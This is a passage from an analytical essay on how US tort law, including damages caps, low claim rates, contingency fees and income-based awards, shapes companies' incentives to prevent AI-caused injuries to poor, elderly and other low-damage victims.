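These simulations assume that people would have brought the same claims with the cap in place, but in reality they brought far fewer. Between 2003 and 2009, total malpractice payouts fell by 80 percent for the elderly and 78 percent for younger adults, according to Center for Justice & Democracy's *The Disparate Impact of “Tort Reform”*, a campaign group's summary of a later book by the Texas researchers. The elderly's share of the money had been rising for years, but it fell from 14 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2009, The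 Texas Lawbook reported. In the published version of their study, Paik, Black and colleagues (2012) conclude that the reform reduced payouts to the elderly disproportionately. The extra loss was small compared with the overall fall, which other restrictions passed in 2003 may have partly caused.

The Texas results support the argument most strongly for people who died and people without jobs. The evidence from both states is mixed for the elderly. The Texas data do not include the patient's sex or the severity of the injury, so they cannot be used to test Finley's findings about women.

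### Deaths for which grief does not count

Some states limit payment for deaths without using a cap. Their wrongful-death laws let relatives recover only their financial loss, which excludes grief and the loss of the person's companionship. In New York, the main example, the constitution forbids the legislature to cap what a family recovers for a death, but the wrongful-death statute compensates only "pecuniary" injuries.

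Florida allows damages for grief, so its verdicts give an idea of how much money this rule can exclude. In the 96 death verdicts Finley found there from 1989 to 1999, noneconomic damages made up 89 percent of the average award for a woman's death and 66 percent for a man's.

If the retired person in the example died instantly and supported nobody, the family could claim little beyond funeral expenses in New York. The estate's claim for suffering before death could be large if an AI health adviser missed a cancer and the patient died slowly, but it would be worth nothing if a self-driving car killed a pedestrian instantly.

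New York's legislature has repeatedly passed the Grieving Families Act, which would let close relatives recover damages for grief. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed versions of it in January 2023, December 2023 and December 2024, objecting that it would raise insurance premiums and strain hospitals. So companies in New York still have little financial reason to prevent the instant death of someone without earnings or dependents.

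### Which caps would protect an AI developer

Most of the evidence on caps comes from claims against doctors and hospitals, and many caps protect only them. California's cap covers licensed health-care providers sued for professional negligence. A company that sells a diagnostic program to a hospital is usually not a licensed provider. If the program and a doctor both miss a tumor, the cap would limit the hospital's liability for the patient's suffering but probably not the developer's.

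A malpractice cap could still weaken the developer's incentives indirectly. A hospital that expects to pay less for injuries has less reason to pay extra for a safer program. And a company that ran its own licensed clinic, with an AI system advising patients, might qualify for the cap itself.

Other caps apply to personal injuries whoever caused them. The Maryland Association for Justice counts eight states that limit noneconomic damages in all such cases. Maryland's cap began at $350,000 in 1986. It has risen by $15,000 a year since 1995 and reached $980,000 in October 2026. Colorado raised its general cap to $1.5 million in 2025.

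Finley describes a Maryland case in which a general cap applied outside medicine. A man living illegally in an apartment building kidnapped and assaulted a 25-year-old waitress there, and a jury held the building's owner liable. She could return to work, so the whole $800,000 award was noneconomic, and the cap reduced it to $350,000. The same law could protect the maker of a chatbot or a self-driving car that seriously injured someone with low earnings.

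Maryland considered repealing its cap in 2026. The Senate bill died on April 13, according to BillTrack50's *Civil Actions* (2026), and the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) lists the House version as referred for further study. A separate bill that would have assigned liability for driverless vehicles to their automated systems also failed, according to The Daily Record's *4 civil liability changes that failed to pass in MD General Assembly* (2026).

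In most states, caps would do little to protect a developer that is not a health-care provider. Courts can also change which states have caps. By 2014 they had upheld caps in at least 16 states and struck them down in at least 11, according to an analysis for the New Mexico Legislature. A developer that offers one product nationwide cannot easily make it safer only for users in states without a cap, so caps in eight states may affect its design only modestly. Caps could matter more to a robotaxi company, which chooses the cities where it operates.

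### The case for caps

Businesses defend caps mainly as a way to control the cost of insurance. Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) shows that the insurers Allstate and Medical Mutual and the delivery company UPS filed testimony against Maryland's repeal bill. Kelly and Mello explain in *Are Medical Malpractice Damages Caps Constitutional* that lawmakers expect insurers to charge less if payouts are smaller and easier to predict. Predictability might be especially valuable for new AI products, since insurers have few past claims to base premiums on.

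Caps on pain and suffering awards probably reduce payouts. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms* (Avraham 2007) found that they lowered both the number of malpractice settlements and the average payment between 1991 and 1998. A later study of caps from the 1990s and 2000s (abstract published by Public Citizen) found strong evidence of both effects, and found that stricter caps had larger effects.

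In a 2005 article in the *New York University Law Review*, Sharkey instead found that caps had no significant effect on total compensatory damages, perhaps because lawyers facing a cap work harder to prove economic losses and juries award more for them. If so, this helps people with few economic losses the least. An expert can argue for a higher estimate of a manager's future salary, for example, but a retired person has no future salary to estimate.

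The evidence on premiums is less favorable to caps. Finley cites a 2003 report by Weiss Ratings, an independent rating agency, which found that caps reduced insurers' median payouts by 15.7 percent, while doctors' premiums rose faster in states with caps than in those without. But states often adopt caps because premiums are already rising, so the increases may have led to the caps. Finley also mentions a study based on doctors' own reports, which estimated that caps and similar reforms could slow premium growth by about 8 percent.

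Malpractice premiums in Texas fell by around half after the state's 2003 cap. But researchers who studied Texas claims found no change in lawsuits or payouts that could explain the sharp rise in premiums beforehand, according to an abstract on Public Citizen's blog. Hyman, Black and Paik (2012) also found no evidence that the cap had improved patients' access to doctors, another benefit its supporters had promised.

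Supporters also argue that no amount of money can undo pain. California's $250,000 limit reflected this view. Its principal sponsor later told a researcher that this sum, properly invested and paid on top of medical and other needs, was thought enough to improve a victim's quality of life. This reasoning is based on how much money helps the victim and leaves out how much a company must expect to pay before it takes worthwhile precautions.

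Studdert and his co-authors suggested replacing the flat cap on pain and suffering awards with a schedule or sliding scale. If the amounts rose with the severity of the injury, insurers could still predict what they would owe, and a paralyzed cleaner would not face the same limit as someone with a much milder injury.

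## Why many injured people never sue or recover

A company pays for an injury only if the victim notices it, realizes that someone else's carelessness may have caused it, finds a lawyer, wins or settles the case, and collects the money. Claims drop out at each stage, which lowers the recovery rate.

The best evidence on recovery rates comes from hospitals, because researchers can read patients' records and find injuries that nobody complained about. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers examined more than 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) estimated from these records that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims statewide, or 7.6 injuries per claim. This ratio overstates a victim's chance of claiming, because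 most of the claims concerned care that the reviewers did not consider negligent. When the researchers matched claims to individual patients, they found that fewer than 2 percent of negligently injured patients had claimed.

*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) did the same with 14,700 records from 1992. Reviewers found 161 negligent injuries, four of which led to claims. The estimated chance of a claim was 2.5 percent, or 3.8 percent if the injury caused significant or major disability. With only four claims, these estimates are rough, but they are close to the New York figure.

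Some claims also fail. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) cites studies in which 32 to 89 percent of the claims that outside experts considered valid ended in payment. If valid claims in Utah and Colorado were paid at similar rates, only about one or two in every 100 negligently injured patients there recovered anything.

The two-group example at the start assumed recovery rates of 40 percent for A and 10 percent for B. With a recovery rate of 2 percent, the company would expect to pay group A only $400,000, so it would not make the $4 million fix for either group. So very low recovery rates weaken protection for everyone and can leave little difference between the groups. But the hospital figures are decades old and include many minor injuries. People also notice a car crash more easily than a missed diagnosis, so recovery rates for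 some AI accidents could be much higher.

Few negligently injured patients claim, but *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* reports that they are more than 20 times as likely to do so as other patients. In the Utah and Colorado records, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed, compared with 14 of the other 14,539. The second group made more claims only because it was much larger. Preventing negligent injuries therefore reduces a hospital's risk of being sued, although that risk was already small.

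### What a lawyer needs from a case

Most victims cannot afford to pay a lawyer by the hour. In the United States they usually agree to a contingency fee instead, under which the lawyer receives a share of any award, typically 33 to 40 percent, and no fee if the case fails. The lawyer also pays expenses such as expert witnesses and travel, and is reimbursed from the award only if the case succeeds.

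Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of winning $200,000, but the case will cost $150,000 in expenses. If the lawyer took one-third of the full award, about $66,700, the fee and expenses would exceed the award and the patient would get nothing. If the lawyer instead took one-third of the $50,000 left after expenses, the patient would receive about $33,300 and the lawyer about $16,700. Over ten such cases, the lawyer would on average earn about $150,000 from the nine won and lose $150,000 in expenses on the one lost. That leaves no pay for hundreds of hours of work on each case, so the lawyer declines.

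With the same expenses and chance of winning, a $600,000 award would give the lawyer an average profit of $120,000. Two patients with equally strong evidence of the same mistake can therefore have very different chances of finding a lawyer if one earned much more than the other.

Victims rarely receive compensation without a lawyer. According to a study Shepherd cites, people representing themselves brought only 0.1 percent of the malpractice claims that ended in payment.

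In May 2012, Shepherd emailed an online survey about which cases lawyers accept to 23,026 addresses. Of the 464 lawyers who completed it, 259 mainly represented malpractice plaintiffs. About 77 percent of those who answered the question on screening rejected more than 90 percent of the cases they looked at. Asked for their main reason, 39 percent said the damages were too low and 12 percent said the case was too complex or expensive. Most of the others cited weak evidence of negligence or causation, so many rejected cases may not have been valid claims.

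Shepherd also asked for the smallest potential award that would persuade them to take a case:

| Chance of winning | Median minimum award | Lawyers requiring at least $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | 28% |
| 51% | $500,000 | 71% |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | 83% |

Many of the email addresses were out of date or belonged to lawyers in other fields, so Shepherd could not calculate a response rate. Lawyers worried about their practice may have been more likely to answer. But an earlier RAND survey also found that about half of malpractice lawyers would reject a case worth less than $250,000.

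Lawyers seem to be more flexible in practice than these answers suggest. Insurers' data from 1985 to 2010 show median payments of only $100,000 to $150,000 for a patient's death, depending on the type of error. Lawyers may have hoped for more when they took those cases, or expected to settle at little expense. The lawyers in Shepherd's survey spent an average of about $58,000 on a case that settled and $97,000 on one they won before a jury. Shepherd concludes that 95 percent of malpractice victims will struggle to find a lawyer unless their damages are well above what is typical for their injury. That is probably too pessimistic, because the typical payments come from claims that victims managed to bring. Still, the number of payments below an inflation-adjusted $250,000 fell by more than half between the late 1980s and 2010, while the number of larger payments stayed roughly constant.

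Caps on damages can make lawyers refuse cases they would otherwise take. Suppose the manager, the cleaner and the retired person from the previous section each had about an even chance of winning. Without a cap, each could win more than $1 million, well above the median lawyer's $500,000 minimum. With the $250,000 cap, the manager could still win $1.25 million, but the cleaner could win only $450,000 and the retired person $350,000. A company's expected liability to these two might then fall to almost nothing.

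In a Texas survey described by Shepherd, sixty lawyers said before and after the state's 2003 damages cap how willing they would be to represent three hypothetical patients with disfigured faces. They became less willing to represent each of the three, and the drop was largest for patients with low economic damages. Low awards can therefore reduce expected liability both by making each payment smaller and by reducing the share of injured people who recover anything.

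### Whether poor, uninsured and older patients claim less

If lawyers prefer clients with high lost earnings, poor and retired people should claim less often after the same injury. *Do the poor sue more?* (Burstin, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) tested this with the New York hospital records. It matched each of 51 patients who had claimed with five who had not, based on whether medical treatment had injured them and how badly. The odds of having claimed were about one-fifth as high for poor patients as for other patients, and about one-tenth as high for uninsured patients. Among injured patients, the elderly were also less likely to claim. Race and gender made no independent difference.

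The estimates are very uncertain because there were so few claimants. For uninsured patients, the data are consistent with anything from almost no claims to nearly the normal rate. The sample was also too small to look only at victims of negligence.

In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues compared 109 patients who had suffered negligent injuries but had not claimed with 256 people who had claimed. Compared with privately insured patients, those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had 3.6 times the odds of being in the group that did not claim. Patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, had 3.5 times the odds. Patients aged 75 or older had seven times the odds of those aged 18 to 44. Low-income and uninsured patients had about twice the odds of their comparison groups, but those differences could have been due to chance. The researchers had to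 estimate income from each person's age and zip code, and they did not know which of the 256 claimants had suffered negligence.

Other evidence conflicts with this. Viser (2022), in *The Economics of Injustice*, describes a 1991 study in Maryland that found no difference in claim rates between Medicaid patients and others. Many of the Medicaid claimants had joined the program only after the alleged injury, perhaps because the injury had cost them their income. *Injury liability and the decision to file a medical malpractice claim* reports that neither family income nor the mother's education affected whether families claimed for injuries to their children. In that study, families with health insurance were less likely to claim, the opposite of the New York result.

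Patients in the two public programs also received different shares of malpractice money. In 1990, Medicare patients accounted for 32 percent of hospital discharges but received 9.6 percent of the money. Medicaid patients accounted for 14 percent of discharges and received 17 percent. One possible reason is that Medicaid pays for many births, and a baby with brain damage may need decades of care.

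Older people file far fewer malpractice suits than their hospital use would predict. In a Wisconsin study, they filed 10 percent of suits, while nationally they accounted for nearly a third of hospital admissions in 1984. Their share of suits was close to their 12.7 percent share of the population, but hospital use is the better comparison because expected liability depends on how many injuries lead to payment. The gap can narrow. In Texas, older people's rate of paid claims rose from 20 percent of younger adults' rate in 1988 to 66 percent in 2003, before the state restricted malpractice suits.

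The evidence that older patients claim less is fairly strong, but it is mixed for poor and uninsured patients. The New York study does not support the idea that race has a separate effect.

Injurers may also misjudge who will sue. Viser cites a survey of California doctors in which 57 percent of those who did not accept Medicaid patients said a higher risk of being sued was an important reason. Good claims data would make a company less likely to make this mistake, but until it has such data, its beliefs about who sues may matter more than actual recovery rates.

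### Obstacles that AI adds

AI can make an injury harder to notice. When a landlord's screening program wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant may see only the rejection, and when a hospital's program ranks a patient too low, the patient may know only that the wait was long. Neither can easily tell that a program was involved. Even someone who knows this may be unable to find out whether the program makes more errors for people like them, because that requires comparing many cases, and the company usually has the records.

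A victim who does suspect the program must still prove that someone's carelessness caused the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) argues that the opacity of AI systems makes this difficult and expensive. It discusses AI tools that give legal advice, but a patient suing over a diagnostic program would have similar problems. The patient would need technical experts to examine the program and medical experts to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. In the contingency-fee example, another $50,000 for a software expert would raise expenses to the full $200,000 award.

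Users may also have signed away some of their rights. Amir and colleagues found that many providers of AI legal tools disclaim liability in their terms of service and describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help" instead of advice. Companies can require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Courts do not enforce every such term, but someone who believes an unenforceable waiver may still decide not to sue. People who never accepted the terms are usually freer to sue. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi normally hasn't agreed to any terms, and a patient may have no contract with the developer whose program the hospital uses.

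Negligence law almost entirely excludes some losses. If a careless driver breaks someone's arm, the victim can claim lost wages as well as medical costs. But American courts generally do not let people sue for negligence when they have lost only money, unless they had a special relationship with the defendant, such as that of client and lawyer. Courts also limit claims for emotional distress without physical injury, with exceptions for some people, such as some who were in immediate physical danger. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* attributes these limits partly to defendants and their insurers having only so much money to pay for injuries.

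These rules matter for AI because many of its errors make people lose money, a job or a home without hurting them physically. If a program wrongly stops someone's welfare payments, a negligence claim against its developer may fail even if the victim can prove every detail. The loss may be small in dollars but most of what a poor person has to live on. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and credit reporting, cover some of these errors.

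### Dividing the blame and collecting the money

Several parties, including the victim, may share the blame for an AI accident. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 20 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $80,000. Some states bar recovery if the victim's fault reaches 50 or 51 percent, and a few bar it if the victim is at fault to any degree.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how jurors might divide fault. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each person two of four imaginary accidents involving generative AI. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

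Thirty-six percent of participants had assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their two cases. One participant, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. Once the AI system was no longer an option, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user. Under comparative negligence, this change would cut the victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

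How common such shifts were depends on who should take on the AI system's share of the blame. If the company should take on all of it, 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system moved some of that blame to the victim or user instead. But removing one party naturally raises everyone else's percentage. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, and found extra blame on the victim or user in only 27 percent of answers. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively moved blame away from the company.

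In one case, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had made with AI, and ignored a warning to see a doctor. The researchers wrote the case so that he would bear much of the blame. Participants assigned him an average of 64 percent of the fault, enough for him to recover nothing in a state with a 50 percent bar.

Finally, the researchers explained how fault percentages affect payment. Some groups learned a rule with a threshold, at which a small change in fault could make a large difference to what the victim received. Only 10 of 258 answers in these groups changed enough to cross it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without a threshold. The results suggest that jurors would seldom adjust their findings to preserve a victim's award. But participants read short descriptions and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and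 deliberate. The experiment also did not compare rich and poor victims, so it cannot show whether poor victims receive more of the blame.

Shifting blame from the company to the user can reduce what the victim recovers as much as shifting it to the victim, because the user may have no money to pay. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim cannot collect the user's share from the company. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything the two owe from either one. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who are careless with generative AI.

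Even a company may be unable to pay. Amir and colleagues point out that a small start-up can give faulty advice to thousands of people and owe far more than it owns. Large companies have also gone bankrupt over injury claims. Under one bankruptcy plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, some people who had become addicted might have received the minimum payment of $3,500. The Supreme Court later rejected the plan because the bankruptcy court had exceeded its powers, not because the payments were too low.

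### Class actions, advocates and cheaper legal help

Victims can make small claims worth bringing by joining together. If a faulty program costs 10,000 people $300 each, none of them can afford to sue alone, but a class action for all of them would be worth $3 million. American courts allow class actions more readily when the victims' losses are similar. Physical injuries usually differ too much, so lawyers tend to file separate claims and share the work.

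AI accidents may suit this approach better than most medical mistakes, because one flaw can injure many people in the same way. Suppose $100,000 of the $150,000 in the earlier example pays for experts to examine the program, and 20 victims share that cost. Expenses fall to $55,000 per victim. A lawyer who receives one-third of what remains after expenses would then make an average profit of $38,000 on a $200,000 case instead of breaking even. Sharing the cost helps poor victims as well as rich ones, provided the flaw injures enough people. If it affects only speakers of an uncommon language, there may be few victims to share the cost.

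Companies can block many class actions through their terms of service. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause that required customers to bring their claims individually. In 2024, a federal court in Maryland paused an AI case against Microsoft for arbitration, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

Advocacy groups can take cases that would lose money for an ordinary lawyer, and a single victory may force a company to change a product for everyone. But they can take only a few of many cases, and publicly funded legal-aid lawyers can do little to help with the rest. Studdert and colleagues note that federal rules bar legal-aid lawyers from taking cases that could earn a fee, such as malpractice claims, except in extenuating circumstances.

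AI may help more people bring claims. Amir and colleagues give the example of a passenger whose $50 flight the airline has canceled. Ordinary legal advice would cost $500, so the passenger has little reason to pursue a refund. If an AI adviser costs $10, the claim becomes worthwhile, and the airline has more reason to offer a fair settlement. A chatbot can also tell people that they may have a claim, which could help those who would never have thought of calling a lawyer.

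Bad advice from AI can hurt the people who rely on it, however. Amir and colleagues cite a case in which a court penalized a man without a lawyer for filing legal citations that AI had made up. Defendants can also use AI to contest claims more cheaply. AI can reduce the cost of legal research and drafting, but a patient suing over a missed diagnosis will still usually need to pay expert witnesses and obtain the developer's internal records.

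## Shifting risk to people whose injuries cost less, and whether that is efficient

When some people's injuries cost a company less, it may have a reason to shift risk to them from people whose injuries cost more. Legal scholars call this targeting, which Dominioni defines as "the redirection of unintentionally created expected harm". The company's business creates some risk without any intent to hurt anyone, and the company can influence who bears that risk. Avraham and Yuracko (2017) argue in *Torts and Discrimination* that American tort law encourages companies to target people by race and sex, because courts use separate statistical tables for each group.

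### Buses, trucks, factories and implants

The main example comes from Avraham (2015), a draft of the same article. A company drives children to private schools in white and black neighborhoods, some for boys and some for girls. It has safe new buses and riskier old ones, and good drivers and inexperienced ones. If courts set damages using tables split by race and sex, the company can cut its costs by sending the best drivers and buses to the white boys and the worst to the black girls.

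Figures that Avraham uses later in the draft show how this works. A serious injury costs a white boy or a black girl $1 million in medical care, pain and other losses. The boy also loses $1 million in future income, and the girl loses $500,000. A child's risk of injury is 0.3 percent with an ordinary driver and 0.2 percent with a better one. Suppose the company carries 1,000 white boys and 1,000 black girls, and has enough better drivers for only one group.

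| | Better drivers for the boys | Better drivers for the girls |
|---|---|---|
| Boys injured | 2 | 3 |
| Girls injured | 3 | 2 |
| Damages, if everyone recovers in full | $8.5 million | $9 million |

Five children suffer injuries either way, but the company saves $500,000 by giving the boys the better drivers.

Avraham's other examples involve delivery trucks, a polluting factory, and a maker of plastic surgery implants. In some, the company changes how carefully it acts, and in others it changes where it acts.

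| Example | What the company does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Gives white boys the better drivers and buses | Care level |
| Delivery trucks | Drives more slowly in white neighborhoods | Care level |
| Delivery trucks | Reroutes trucks through black neighborhoods, where speeding costs it less | Activity level |
| Factory | Builds in a black neighborhood instead of a white one | Activity level |
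| Factory | Installs pollution controls only if the neighbors are white | Care level |
| Implants | Tests breast implants less than chin implants, which men also use | Care level |

Avraham acknowledges that the implant example is the least certain. Women's longer life expectancy can raise their awards for future medical care and pain, and juries may award women more for damage to their appearance. If those parts of the award outweighed lost earnings, the company would have more reason to test breast implants.

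A patient's poor prognosis, like a victim's income, race or sex, can reduce the damages an injurer pays. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, describes a hospital unit whose patients have only a 30 percent chance of recovery, even with good care. If a careless doctor destroys that chance, the patient's family usually cannot prove that the carelessness made a difference, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Under the traditional rule the family receives nothing, so a hospital could save money by assigning its weakest doctors to its sickest patients. Many courts now award a share of the loss equal to the lost chance, here 30 percent.

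A company can end up with the same unequal pattern of risk whether or not its managers think about race. The manager of the bus company might knowingly assign black girls to the old buses because their injuries cost the company less. Another manager might ask for the schedule with the lowest expected claims, based on past payments, and get the same result without knowing any passenger's race. A third might never compare the routes and just replace a bus whenever a large claim draws attention to it, which would leave the old buses on the routes that produce few large claims. This third company neglects the girls without moving any risk toward them, much as the company in the opening example neglected group B. Avraham found no internal document in which a company had chosen its victims by their expected tort damages.

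Insurance can weaken the incentive to shift risk to people whose injuries cost less. Avraham notes that car insurers raise a driver's premium after an accident without regard to the victim's race or sex. An insured driver therefore saves nothing by hitting someone who would receive lower damages, but a large company that pays its own claims would save money.

### The same duty of care, but different damages

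Porat imagines a driver who hits one pedestrian in a rich neighborhood and another in a poor one, at the same speed and in the same conditions. The driver will on average owe much more for the accident in the rich neighborhood, even though courts do not openly require people to be more careful around the rich. Porat found no decision suggesting that the standard of care differs between such places.

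In Porat's example, the expected harm is 15 if the potential victims have high incomes and 5 if they have low incomes. Courts ignore this difference when they set the standard of care, and require precautions costing up to 10 in both cases.

| | High-income victims | Low-income victims |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a careless injurer expects to pay | 15 | 5 |
| Most that courts require the injurer to spend on care | 10 | 10 |
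| Most that the injurer will actually spend | 10 | 5 |
| Efficient limit if everyone's life and limbs have equal value | 10 | 10 |
| Efficient limit if their value depends on income | 15 | 5 |

The injurer spends 10 on care in the rich neighborhood and owes no damages, but in the poor neighborhood it would rather pay damages of 5 than spend 10 on care. Injurers who worry that a court might wrongly find them careless may spend even more than 10 to protect the rich.

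Combining unequal damages with a single standard of care is inefficient however one values the victims. Poor people get too little protection if everyone's life and limbs have equal value, and rich people get too little if that value depends on income. Porat concludes that courts should either award equal damages or set different standards of care. To be consistent, anyone who defends unequal awards as efficient should also want courts to require less care toward poor people, for example by letting people drive faster in poor neighborhoods.

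### The economic case for unequal awards

Avraham opposes targeting but explains why many economists would find it hard to object to. In the school bus example, a better driver lowers each child's risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth $2,000 to the boy (0.1 percent of $2 million) and $1,500 to the girl. Suppose the better driver costs an extra $1,800 per child. The boy's family would gain by paying for the better driver, but the girl's family would be better off with the ordinary driver and $1,600 in cash. The company could pay her family that amount and still save $200.

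This defense has four premises:

- A company should spend on a precaution up to the value of the losses it prevents, and no more.
- The value of a loss is what the victim would pay to avoid it.
- Poorer people would pay less to avoid the same injury.
- If the result seems unfair to poorer people, the government should give them money through taxes and benefits.

Avraham reports that defenders could also argue that courts would override people's preferences by making companies spend more on their safety than those people would spend themselves.

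Kaplow and Shavell (1994) accept part of this defense in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. They write that it is often efficient for damages to reflect the victim's income, because earnings indicate the size of the economic loss.

A notorious 1991 World Bank memo, signed by Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, contains a cruder version of this argument. According to the memo, the cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, and the economic logic of "dumping a load of toxic waste in the lowest wage country" is impeccable. The passage may have been ironic, but its conclusion follows from the idea that harm consists of lost earnings. Avraham treats the memo as a sign that companies consider liability when they choose where to build, but it is poor evidence of that because the passage concerns costs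 to society and does not mention what a polluter would have to pay in court.

### When it helps to know the victim's income

Few critics dispute that precautions should match the losses they prevent. But even if income is part of the loss, basing each award on the victim's income does not always lead to better precautions. Kaplow and Shavell say in a footnote that their argument assumes injurers know something in advance about the loss they might cause. If injurers know only the average loss for all victims, awarding every victim that average gives injurers equally good incentives.

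A driver passing through an unfamiliar town, for example, cannot adjust their driving to the earnings of whoever might step into the road. Porat adds that even when people can identify likely victims, they often cannot tailor their precautions. Doctors at a public hospital cannot practically vary the standard of care with each patient's income. In such cases courts could award every victim average damages without weakening deterrence, and would save the cost of estimating each person's lost earnings. Awards based on individual income improve deterrence only when the injurer can distinguish between potential victims and treat them differently, and those are also the cases in which the injurer can shift risk to people whose injuries cost less.

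Avraham also argues for basing awards on the median loss, which is less sensitive to a few very high earners than the average. Suppose 99 people would each lose $1,000 in an accident and one person would lose $101,000, so the average loss is $2,000. If courts award everyone $2,000, Avraham says, injurers will spend too much on protecting the 99 and too little on protecting the one. The median award, $1,000, would be right for the 99. But the median works only if the injurer can protect each person separately. If one precaution protects all 100, it is worth up to $200,000, but with awards of $1,000 the injurer would spend no more than $100,000.

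### What lost earnings leave out

People who die lose more than their future pay. The human-capital approach in economics values a life by the income the person would have earned, and Porat cites critics who object that it ignores the pleasure of living. It would also put almost no value on a retired person's life. Injured survivors can claim noneconomic damages, but Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, points out that courts in most states do not compensate for a dead person's lost enjoyment of life, even though everyone has a duty to avoid careless killing. Awards for deaths are therefore too low for rich and poor alike, and they fall short by the largest proportion for people with little income.

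Porat rejects the possible defense that income still matters because it reflects how much a person produces, which benefits other people too, although he thinks the question ultimately depends on values. He sees no reason why the law could not be efficient in a society that valued everyone's life and limbs equally.

Income is also an imperfect measure of what someone can produce. Avraham describes how discrimination can sustain itself. Employers who expect women to leave their jobs early may offer them less training and fewer promotions. Some women then sensibly put more time into raising children, which seems to confirm what the employers believed. Their wages end up below what they could have produced if employers had treated them equally, so a court that uses those wages to measure the loss will underestimate it.

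Avraham concedes that accidents are too rare for low awards to discourage many children from studying, although people might avoid dangerous jobs if employers had little reason to keep workers safe. The argument also applies only to the part of a wage gap that discrimination causes, because an engineer may produce more than a cleaner even in a fair labor market.

Another dispute concerns wealth. Rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk of death, partly because they have more money to enjoy while they are alive. Porat and the legal economist Avraham Tabbach argue that this extra amount should not count from society's point of view, because someone else inherits the money. Without it, they say, rich and poor people would pay the same, other things being equal. The argument does not extend to nonfatal injuries.

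In Avraham's view, Porat and Tabbach's argument does not cover future earnings either. He gives the example of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, whose heirs will receive his fortune if he dies at 70, but who would never have created it if he had died at 18. The argument is therefore more convincing for people who are already rich than for young people who are likely to earn a lot.

### The value of a statistical life

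Economists who study safety rules usually measure what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. A retired person who would pay $100 counts as much as a banker who would pay the same.

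According to Avraham, American agencies assign the same monetary value to every life when they compare a rule's costs and benefits. This is partly practical, because rules on air pollution or highway design protect large and mixed populations, and using one value saves the agency from estimating what each group would pay. It also spares the government from announcing that some citizens' lives are worth less than others'.

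Some economists would prefer figures that vary with income, because people with higher incomes will pay more for safety. Porat cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 2000 that on the usual measures "the value of life for more affluent populations should be greater". Figures could also vary by age, since an older person usually has fewer years of life to lose. But older people might not pay less for safety, because they may have more savings than the young and fewer other uses for the money.

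A single figure can help or hurt poor people, depending on who pays for the precaution. Suppose the residents of a poor town would each pay at most $50 for a filter on a local factory, while an agency using the national figure values the filter at $100 per resident. If the agency orders the filter and the residents pay $80 each through higher bills, each is $30 worse off by their own estimate. If the factory's owners pay, each resident gains $50 worth of benefit.

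### What people would pay and what they would accept

The same distinction matters in tort law. Families who use the school bus may pay for better drivers through higher fares, so the argument that courts should not make them buy more safety than they want has some merit. But a pedestrian does not pay a delivery company to drive slowly, so a court that makes the company pay for the pedestrian's safety does not override any choice the pedestrian has made about spending.

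One can instead ask how much money people in the pedestrian's position would accept to bear the risk. Dominioni reports that this amount is often higher than what people would pay to avoid the same risk. How much they would pay also depends on their wealth. A family with $5,000 in savings could refuse $20,000 to let a factory in, even though it could not offer that much to keep the factory away.

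Economists and lawyers disagree about which measure courts should use. The amount people would accept to bear a risk seems more appropriate when they are strangers to the company, because this measure assumes that the company has no right to endanger them for free. It would probably narrow the gap in damages between rich and poor but not close it, because someone who urgently needs money may accept a risk for a sum that a richer person would turn down.

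Even among customers, unequal awards can work against the poor. Porat cites an earlier article by Avraham about products that everyone buys at the same price. Suppose a product seriously injures one in every 1,000 buyers. Half the buyers are rich and would receive $2 million each if injured, and half are poor and would receive $1 million. If every injured buyer recovers damages, the maker must add $1,500 to the price to cover them. Rich buyers get back an average of $2,000 and poor buyers $1,000, so the poor subsidize the rich. If courts awarded everyone $1.5 million, rich and poor buyers would both get back an average of $1,500, the same amount they had paid for damages.

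Porat mentions the worry that equal awards might make victims careless, or even lead them to invite an injury, if they expect to receive more than they think the injury is worth. It seems unlikely that many people would risk losing a leg for this reason, and Porat notes that the problem disappears when victims cannot affect the risk, as with children on a bus.

### Whether dislike of targeting counts as a cost

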